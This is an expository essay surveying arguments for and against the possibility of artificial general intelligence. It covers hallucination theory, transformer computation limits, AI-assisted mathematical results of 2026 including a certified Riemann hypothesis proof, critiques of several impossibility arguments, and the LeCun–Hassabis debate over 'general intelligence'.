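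The result therefore cannot be used to predict how accurate any actual model will be, but it does show that the diagonal argument cannot explain a particular error rate, because the argument is compatible with every rate above zero. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the training method. But their guarantee assumes that nobody studies the finished model and picks questions it gets wrong.

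### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked three popular language models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None gave the correct title or year. The paper explains such errors statistically and predicts which questions will produce them.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a *calibrated* model must hallucinate at a rate that is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. A model is calibrated if, for example, the statements to which it gives a probability of 70% are true 70% of the time. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. Then about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new to the model, and a calibrated model assigns about that much probability to unseen birthdays. But a person's name doesn't indicate the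 date, so almost any date the model fills in will be wrong.

The 2025 paper extends this to other errors by comparing writing statements with sorting valid statements from invalid ones. If a model produced only valid statements, we could sort statements by the probabilities it gives them. So when the training data do not allow reliable sorting, a model that learns to imitate the data will produce errors, even if the data contain none.

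Developers then train models further and compare them on tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. With a penalty of 9 points, guessing pays only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right:

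| Chance that the guess is right | Average score without a penalty | Average score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | −3.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |

These causes are practical, because developers can change the tests, let the model look up facts, or train it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers only from a stored list or a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate. But it would be of little use, so developers need to reduce errors while still having the model answer most questions.

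Under the statistical theory, a model that never hallucinates can never discover anything. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the framework of the 2024 theorem has no separate notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the source documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if that statement is a correct proof of a new theorem.

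Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes how a model combines the knowledge in its parts as an auction in which the parts compete to shape the answer. He proves that when the parts compete over a fact that they all hold, no way of combining them can meet four conditions at once: the parts report their knowledge truthfully, the combination adds no confidence that the parts did not supply, every relevant part contributes, and the answer is the best that the available knowledge supports.

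In his example, a user asks how talks between two countries ended. The model has learned that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but not the outcome. It can invent a 15% tariff cut, or report the little it knows and disappoint the user. If the parts do not compete in this way, there is no conflict.

Karpowicz stresses that his theorem concerns excess confidence, which can accompany true answers as well as false ones, and that the amount of excess depends on how we divide the model into parts. He compares the theorem with Gödel's only as speculation, and his proofs don't use the comparison. His result describes a tradeoff in the design of answers, so it doesn't support the claim that every algorithm has a blind spot.

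### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Some limits of language models follow from the theory of computation. Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a fixed number of layers to choose the next token. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, which makes training fast, but the number of layers stays the same for longer problems.

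Suppose five cups in a row hide five different coins. We give the model a list of shuffles and ask where each coin ends up. We can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for about a thousand shuffles and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds grows without limit as the list gets longer, while the number of layers in the model stays the same.

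Most complexity theorists think no cleverer method could work in a fixed number of rounds, but this is unproven. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, in one pass, a transformer that calculates with limited precision can do no more than a certain type of circuit with a fixed number of layers of simple counting units. If the standard conjecture about these circuits is right, no such transformer can track the coins through lists of every length in one pass, however much training it gets.

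The limit disappears if the model may write down intermediate steps. It can write the order of the coins after the first shuffle, read that back, apply the second shuffle, and then do the same for each later shuffle. Each step is easy, and the number of steps grows with the list. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can solve problems like this one if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of that length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the length.

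Every model also has a limit on how much text it can read at once, so it needs external memory for calculations that require more space. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans connected an existing language model, without retraining it, to a memory it could read and write, and showed that the combination can simulate a universal machine.

If the conjecture holds, long lists of shuffles are a blind spot in principle for a transformer that must answer in one pass. This is the closest we have to an observed blind spot of this kind, because models that answer at once do fail on long calculations. But a very short program can track the coins, and so can the same transformer once it can write notes, so the limit comes from using the transformer in one pass. The diagonal theorem still applies to the transformer with notes if it always halts, but the function it misses is different and much more contrived.

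### Failures on unfamiliar tasks

Tests that use unfamiliar tasks come closer to measuring what Keller means by finding regularities. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, a set of puzzles meant to measure how well a system learns something it has not practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

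OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% of these puzzles in 2024. That December, the company's o3 model solved 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing time. A major difference is that o3 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. A harder version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. At least two people had solved each of its puzzles within two attempts, but o3 solved only about 3%. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54%.

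Designers choose new puzzles partly because current systems fail on them, so low early scores are expected. The early models still had a real weakness, since people could solve puzzles that the models could not. Later programs are also algorithms, but with better training and more time to reason, they found rules that earlier programs had missed. Their scores show that much of the weakness was practical.

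Showing that a failure is a blind spot in principle requires a proof that more time and data would never remove it. We have such proofs for functions constructed to contradict a given model, and a conditional one for transformers that answer in one pass. We have no such proof for the invented dissertation titles or the missed puzzles, and we know of changes that help with both.

Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how misleading a single failure can be. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the *zeros* of the zeta function (the points where its value is 0) and implies a tight bound on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026), a member of staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum proportion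 of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, and a full proof followed three months later.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for novelty, because experts know which results are new and can check them. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow hardly any faster than *n*. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the model used advanced results from algebraic number theory to construct sets with more such pairs. The improvement was tiny, since the number of pairs grew as *n* to the power of roughly 1 + 10⁻³⁸. A human mathematician, Will Sawin, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

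In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that if a polynomial map of complex numbers can be reversed near every point, then another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem and that several independent mathematicians verified the result.

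An AI system also discovered an object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. Quanta Magazine suggests that the paper was one reason mathematicians had struggled to find the object, and reports that mathematicians now think the paper is wrong. The system had no guarantee that the object existed.

In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Credit for the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied the allegations. Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on the related problem built on ideas that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous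 problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution in November.

In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker form of Riemann's hypothesis. Human experts had already worked through that proof. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had proved the full hypothesis with Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of an argument.

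The next day, a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

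Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false proof, provided that we trust set theory. By Gödel's second theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency, so some assumption of this kind has to remain. The communities still expressed "full confidence" in the result.

The proof also settles a case of the halting problem. Joseph Shunia's 120-state machine, which halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, must run forever.

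People contributed a good deal to the proof. Alpöge directed the search, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) identifies as a chain of steps called "theta lifts". In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage suspects that Alpöge's success reflects both his skill with AI and his access to better models and more computing power, but does not know how much each mattered.

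People also have to understand the result, and mathematicians can be sure that the hypothesis is true without yet understanding why. Alpöge's attempt at an ordinary written proof passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

### Are these discoveries creative?

Keller can accept all these results, because he considers an AI system and the people who steer it generally intelligent together. But he credits the people with the creative part, and by Alpöge's own account an important idea in this proof came from the program.

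A sceptic could also ask whether AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this was a reasonable question about the earlier results. In a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Choosing the test beforehand rules out picking an easy success afterwards, but other open problems may still be much harder for machines than for people.

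Keller's theoretical argument is harder to connect with these discoveries. Huxiu reports that the main theorems in Alpöge's library depend on only three core axioms. A simple program could list every proof in Lean's formal system in order of length, and would eventually reach a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without anything we would call an idea, but this search would be hopeless in practice. Alpöge and Claude contributed a way to find a proof in a reasonable time.

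So Claude did not have to leave a fixed formal system to make its suggestion, just as a human mathematician does not have to leave one to prove a theorem from the usual axioms. If Keller argues that Claude's contribution was not creative, on the grounds that a program could have listed the proof, he must say the same of almost every published proof. If he allows that finding such a proof can be creative, then algorithms can be creative too.

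He could reserve the word for extending the axioms, which Gödel's theorem leaves to mathematicians. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed no new axioms, so it does not test that ability. But most mathematicians never propose a new axiom either, and we do not usually call them uncreative for that.

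## Do other impossibility arguments succeed where this one is weak?

Keller's theorem correctly shows that a learning system misses some functions, but those functions are contrived, and nothing connects them with work that people want done. Several writers have tried to rule out AGI with arguments that apply to ordinary tasks, such as conversation, business decisions and scientific discovery. These arguments draw on undecidability, the physics of complex systems, biology and the amount of computation required.

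### Schlereth's infinite choice barrier

In 2025 Max Schlereth published what he presents as a formal proof that AGI is impossible. He defines AGI as an algorithmic system that performs all cognitive tasks at or above the human level. For his central theorem, the "infinite choice barrier", he assumes an infinite collection of problems that no program can list, and considers a program that always halts and answers every problem in it. He claims that however large an error we name, the program's answer to some problem will be at least that far from the best one.

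The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to properties of what programs compute, such as doubling every input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can determine for every program whether that program has the property.

Schlereth treats "gives a nearly optimal answer to every problem" as a property of this kind and concludes that no program has it. This does not follow. No program can always tell whether another program doubles its input, but it is easy to write a program that doubles its input. Rice's theorem also applies only to properties that at least one program has, so by using it Schlereth assumes that some program is nearly optimal on every problem, which is what he wants to disprove.

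Schlereth's theorem is also false as stated. No program can list all and only the programs that run forever, so these programs form a collection of the kind the theorem requires. Yet a short program can count the symbols in each one's text without ever making an error. The conclusion does hold for some other problems, such as determining whether programs halt, if wrong answers are penalized heavily enough. But his definition of AGI requires answers as good as a human's, not the best possible ones.

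He also argues that a system with a finite set of symbols cannot invent a concept that lies outside them. His example is an AI that knows only Newtonian physics and so can never reach the idea of relative time. But new ideas do not need new symbols. In special relativity, if one observer gives an event the time *t* and the place *x*, an observer moving at speed *v* gives it the time

*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

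where *c* is the speed of light. Newtonian physicists already used every operation in this formula. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) points out that some universal Turing machines have fewer than two dozen rules, yet can run every known computation. Such a machine can also follow a new set of rules by reading them as data. An AI trained on Newtonian physics might still fail to discover relativity, but the reason would be that it searched badly or lacked the evidence, not that it had too few symbols.

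Schlereth's last limit concerns fields such as entrepreneurship, where a few outcomes are enormous. He models these outcomes with probabilities proportional to *x*^(−α), where α is at most 1, and says that the mean and variance are infinite, so learning cannot converge. No such distribution exists on an unbounded range, because probabilities must add up to 1. With α = 1, the total from 1 up to *N* is proportional to ln *N*, which grows without limit, and with a smaller α it grows even faster.

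Perhaps he meant that the probability of an outcome *above* *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). These distributions exist, and their mean is infinite when α is at most 1. Suppose that the smallest outcome is 1 and the probability of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*. The mean of a sample never converges as the sample grows, because single huge outcomes keep dominating it. But the median is 2, and the median of 10,000 observations will fall between 1.96 and 2.04 about 95% of the time. The mean becomes finite if something limits the stakes. For example, an insurer that pays at most 1,000 per loss pays 1 + ln 1,000 on average, or about 7.9.

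Schlereth adds that the entropy of such data, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome, is undefined. But in this example, the entropy is about 3 bits if we round each outcome down to a whole number. Extreme outcomes make forecasting hard for both algorithms and people.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, do not rely on undecidability. Jobst Landgrebe is an AI entrepreneur and Barry Smith a philosopher, and they accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. Their argument has five premises:

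1. An AGI would need to be at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.

They conclude that AGI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, and that engineers cannot even match the general intelligence of crows. Complex systems, in their sense, have parts that depend on one another, react to their context, and keep evolving instead of staying within a stable range of states.

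Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the argument on *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, the average over time for a single case equals the average over all possible cases. They illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the work of Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability:

average over many players: ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05 per round

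one player over a long time: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 per round

If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150. But a player who wins 50 rounds and loses 50 has 52 cents left.

They argue that machine learning has a similar weakness. Its standard guarantees assume that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. People and their surroundings keep changing, so a model that did well in training may fail later.

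The gamble is easy to model, since two growth factors and their probabilities describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith say it is too simple to represent real complex systems. They may be right, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model. The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a model will fail, either. Conditions can change while many regularities, such as grammar, arithmetic and the behaviour of falling objects, stay the same.

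Landgrebe and Smith answer two objections in their 2026 paper. Some defenders of AGI cite theorems that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. Landgrebe and Smith reply that these theorems do not show that training will find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function. Other defenders cite the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith call this an unproven conjecture and add that simulating a brain would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure.

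In this second reply, they say that we can never obtain a complex system's equations and starting state, not that its behaviour would be uncomputable if we knew them. So even if the whole argument succeeded, it would rule out finding a generally intelligent algorithm by modelling a brain, but it would not show that no such algorithm can exist.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, disputes premises 2 and 4. He says that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without a mathematical proof. They argue that complex systems fit no "known type of mathematical model", which leaves open types that nobody has invented. He suggests that they may have overlooked possibilities, because they name only three kinds of logic that a Turing machine can compute. Rapaport names three more, including one that researchers at his and Smith's university had studied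 for about 40 years. He concludes that they have shown at most a practical limit of current methods.

Rapaport objects to premise 2 by distinguishing simulation from emulation. A program simulates someone's behaviour if it produces the same results by any method, and emulates it if it also works in the same way inside. AI needs only simulation, and the program doesn't have to match a particular person, because human intelligence covers a range and the program only has to fall somewhere within it. It doesn't have to be perfect either. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable. Rapaport would instead compare the total number of serious accidents involving self-driving cars with the total for human drivers.

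Landgrebe and Smith's own account of the brain makes premise 2 harder to defend. They write that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. If they are right, a finite physical system can cope with a changing world without a predictive model of it. They would need to explain why only a copy of the brain could do the same.

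Landgrebe and Smith also reject the evidence from benchmarks, the standard AI tests. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench software problems, after finding signs that several companies' models had been trained on some of the solutions. It had also audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Training on the solutions makes a model's score too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes it too low. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad tests do not prove that a capability is absent.

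They do make a testable prediction, that machines will fail to "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". The paper appeared in October 2026. In November, Claude helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. No training data could have contained this proof, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

### Uses that nobody can list in advance

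Organisms constantly find new uses for things. A brick can hold a door open, crack a nut or stop papers from blowing away. Biologists and psychologists call such opportunities *affordances*, a term that also covers obstacles to an agent's goals. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue as follows:

1. General intelligence requires finding and exploiting new affordances.
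2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance.
3. An algorithm therefore cannot handle them.
4. Organisms can, so only organisms can be generally intelligent.

*The World Is Not a Theorem*, an earlier paper by two of the same three authors (Kauffman and Roli, 2021), goes further on the second premise and argues that set theory does not apply to affordances at all.

The weak point is the move from the second step to the third, because algorithms do not need a list of everything they deal with. The program for even numbers contains no list of them, and it works for numbers nobody has ever written down. In the same way, a program can propose a use for a brick, predict the result and test it.

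A program can list all finite texts, and that list includes every use of an object that someone can describe in English. Most of the texts are nonsense, and perhaps no program can pick out all the useful ones and nothing else. But an agent needs only one use that works for its present purpose, and no organism has ever found all the uses of anything.

Roli and colleagues give the example of a riddle that assigns a value to each of several numbers. The value is the number of closed loops in the digits. An 8 has two loops, and 0, 6 and 9 have one each, so 8096 would give 5. The riddle seems complicated when treated as algebra, and they take it as a case where the solver must switch to another way of seeing the problem. But a program could answer correctly without looking at the shapes, by treating each digit's value as an unknown and, given enough examples, working out all ten values from the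 sums.

They apply the same idea to mathematics, citing Andrew Wiles's description of his work on Fermat's Last Theorem as stumbling through dark rooms until he found each light switch. They say such insights are not algorithmic but offer no proof, and the mathematical discoveries of 2026 count against the claim. They grant that algorithms may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities" but deny that this would be true general intelligence.

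Choosing which uses to try is harder than listing them. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a 2024 paper by Jaeger and co-authors, argues that no algorithm can completely capture how an organism picks out what matters to it. In *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, a 2026 Brain Inspired interview, Jaeger describes the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

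Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, points out that living things build and maintain themselves, so they have needs and can set their own goals. Programs do not make themselves in this way. This difference is real, but it concerns where goals come from, not how well a system can pursue them. An engineer can still be inventive in solving a problem chosen by an employer.

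By this account even bacteria have agency, so agency is not enough for general intelligence. To show that it is necessary, Jaeger would have to identify a task that a system with borrowed goals must fail. Otherwise his argument depends on a definition of general intelligence that includes setting one's own goals, like the one Roli and colleagues adopt.

### Is learning from human data too much work?

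A problem can be solvable in principle but take too long to solve in practice. Computer scientists call a problem *intractable* if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and five colleagues published *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, which claims to prove that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable.

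They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, whose behaviour in a new situation is human-like slightly more often than chance. As Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates it, the program must satisfy

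probability of a human-like response ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of possible behaviours, *B*ₛ contains those that count as human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the size of the situation's description. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*.

This sets a very low standard, so objecting that an AGI need not be perfect would not answer the argument. If the proof worked, fast learning could not produce even a poor imitation of a person.

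The proof uses a problem about data with yes/no labels. We know that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and we have to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that problems of this type are NP-hard, so a fast method for them would also give fast methods for thousands of problems that most experts believe have none.

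Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the labelled data and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program did better than chance, the first case would hold. Otherwise, the second would. Her method would therefore solve the hard problem quickly. If that is impossible, as is usually assumed, no such method exists.

Guerzhoy finds the error in what the data represent. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr Ingenia's task, the examples come from human behaviour, but in the proof they may come from any source that a fast program can imitate. The theorem shows that no fast method learns from *every* such source. To reach their conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard sources.

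He tests the reasoning by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof still works without changes, and it implies that learning to recognise the photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. It would even apply to the trivial task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

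Some sources are too hard to learn from. For example, no fast learner could predict responses generated by a good cryptographic function. But human behavior has structure. People's chess moves follow the rules, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. Learners with a suitable inductive bias can exploit this structure, as image networks do with photographs.

One could try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out algorithms, including cryptographic ones. Guerzhoy replies that they do so with pencil and paper, and that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the written steps. It becomes easier still if the data include a computer program for the algorithm. Leaving these out would make the problem artificially hard.

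Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn. Proving that it is easy or that it is hard would require an exact mathematical description of how people behave, which nobody has.

### Can a program do anything new?

Mappouras and Rossides (2025), in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, define AGI as the ability to innovate in a field and so unlock new functional capabilities. They claim to prove that no algorithm can show a capability that was not already present in it, though they allow that algorithms can combine and rearrange the ones they have.

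The claim depends on what "already present" means. If a capability counts as present whenever the program will eventually show it, the claim is true by definition and rules nothing out. A program that runs all programs would then contain every computable capability from the start, including those that people haven't discovered yet.

If instead a capability is present only when the program can use it at the start, the claim is false. AlphaEvolve could not multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications until its search found the method. The method combines additions and multiplications, but almost everything is a combination in this sense. A novel combines letters, and engineers can build any digital circuit from a single type of component, the NAND gate. If combinations do not count as creative, no human writer or engineer is creative either.

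### A theorem about one's own limits

Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, claims that every finite rule system has at least one theorem it can't produce by itself, the one about its own blind spots. He concludes that an AI system can understand its fundamental limits if someone explains them but can't discover them on its own.

The paper studies systems that rewrite expressions. Its main example has two rules for addition, in which *s*(*x*) stands for the number after *x*:

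0 + *x* → *x*

*s*(*x*) + *y* → *s*(*x* + *y*)

These rules compute 1 + 1 correctly by turning *s*(0) + *s*(0) into *s*(0 + *s*(0)) and then into *s*(*s*(0)), which is 2. If we add two new constants, *a* and *b*, that the rules do not mention, no rule applies to *a* + *b*. This is a genuine limit of the system, because it can never turn *a* + *b* into *b* + *a*, although the two are equal for all numbers.

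Buono then argues that the system cannot derive the statement that it has such limits, "because the rules act on terms, not on themselves". To derive it, he says, the system would have to go through its rules, identify the outermost symbol on the left of each, and determine that some expression matches none of them.

A short program can do all of this. Both rules in the example apply only to expressions with a plus sign, so neither can rewrite 0. A program can also run the same check on its own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows it to obtain. The two addition rules alone are too weak to do this, but Buono's theorem covers only stronger systems, those that can represent their own rules as numbers. In such a system, the rules can act on descriptions of themselves.

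Formal arithmetic is one of these systems, and it proves a good deal about its own limits. It proves that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. It cannot prove this limit unconditionally, because it cannot prove that it is consistent. But Buono's theorem also assumes consistency.

Buono mentions that Gödel's standard argument would also establish the undecidable sentence. That argument is valid, but it proves Gödel's theorem, not the stronger claim that a system can't discover its own limits. He also states that a program can decide whether a system derives a given statement, because it can list all the derivations. But the list is endless, so searching it can confirm only that the system derives a statement, not that it doesn't.

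Buono concedes that language models probably don't meet the theorem's condition about representing their own rules, but he argues that the limit applies when a model works with a proof checker. The combination has a Gödel sentence, as any such formal system does, but it can still prove theorems about what it cannot prove.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines incompleteness with chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors of measurement grow exponentially, so a forecast with an initial error of ε stays within a tolerance of δ only for about

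*T* = (1/λ) ln(δ / *C*ε)

where λ is the rate of growth and *C* a constant. Suppose that errors double every day, *C* is 1, and we measure to within a millionth of the error we can tolerate. The forecast is then good for about 20 days, and instruments a thousand times more accurate add only 10 more.

Ganguly argues that no algorithmic agent can work out, for every possible environment, how far ahead it can predict. Even if this is true, an agent can estimate its range in a particular environment by comparing its past forecasts with what happened, as weather forecasters do. Ganguly concludes only that intelligent algorithms must work within these limits, not that AGI is impossible.

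### What the arguments require

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys several dozen impossibility theorems and concludes that those about deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. Arguments against AGI that start from such theorems also have to assume that general intelligence requires perfection. Schlereth requires nearly optimal answers to every problem, and Buono's argument, once corrected, requires a system to prove its own consistency. Nobody has shown that people can do either, so these standards would disqualify us as well.

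Other arguments rest on an assumption about minds. Landgrebe and Smith assume that brains do something engineers can reproduce only by copying a brain, and Roli and colleagues assume that organisms find uses for things in a way no algorithm can. Like the arguments of Lucas and Penrose, these fail to establish the difference between people and machines that they require. Evidence could still support such a difference, and the best evidence would be an ordinary task that people manage and programs keep failing, however much the programs improve.

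Van Rooij and colleagues make an assumption about the problems a learner meets, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) explains why this matters so much. It defines general intelligence relative to a particular mix of tasks and a limit on resources, and shows that even a small change in the mix can alter whether a system qualifies. A theorem about learning from arbitrary data is therefore weak evidence about learning from human data.

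Of all these arguments, theirs seems the most worth repairing. It does not require perfection, and it could hold even if every brain ran a program, because it is about the difficulty of *finding* that program. But a repaired version would have to show that human behaviour is hard to learn for any program that engineers could build, whatever inductive bias they gave it. It would also have to be consistent with children learning to behave like people within a few years, using a bias that evolution supplied.

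## What should "general intelligence" mean?

Keller's argument depends on premise 4, that general intelligence includes the ability to find arbitrary computable regularities. Most AI researchers use the term for something narrower, but they disagree about what it covers, and some want to drop the term. The definition matters because the theorems about blind spots rule out some kinds of generality for algorithms but not others.

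### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about the term "general intelligence". Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. He called our belief that we are general "simply an illusion".

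LeCun's main example was chess. People play it badly compared with computers because playing well requires exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and our brains are too slow and have too little memory to do that. Computers have been able to do calculus for decades, but robots still can't do what any cat can. LeCun sees intelligence as essentially the ability to predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan.

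Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He called brains "extremely general". He conceded that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that in theory, "in the Turing Machine sense", a general system can learn "anything computable" given enough time, memory and data. He added that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

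Losing to a computer at chess is poor evidence that people lack generality, because chess is only one of the many tasks they can do. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, observed that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him in 1997, would be useless until its programmers adapted it.

### Running every program and learning every pattern

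Hassabis treats two different abilities as one when he appeals to Turing machines. An architecture can *compute* any computable pattern if, for each one, some program or setting of its internal numbers would produce it. It can *learn* any computable pattern only if data about the pattern lead it to such a setting. A new laptop can compute any computable pattern, apart from the limits of its memory, but it learns nothing by itself.

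No algorithm has the second ability. Legg's version of Putnam's proof applies even to predictors with unlimited computing time, storage and data, the three things Hassabis asks for. For every predictor that always halts, there is a computable sequence on which it gets every bit wrong. Gold's theorem gives a similar result for learners whose guesses may run forever.

A universal machine can still run any program someone gives it, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper. Hassabis is therefore right if he means that people and computers can be *taught* any computable pattern, but wrong if he means that they could discover any pattern from examples.

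His claim also undermines his own distinction, since a system that could learn anything computable would in effect be universal. Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors made a similar point in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people can neither act intelligently in every computable environment nor adapt to every computable task. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, they say, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

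The fraction is certainly tiny. A grid of 10 × 10 squares, each black or white, can show 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10³⁰. A system that could represent every rule for sorting these pictures into "yes" and "no" would need about 10³⁰ bits of memory, one for each picture. But almost all of these rules are patternless lists of answers, and no computer could hold them either. We can therefore infer little from the fraction about how many of the *useful* rules people can learn.

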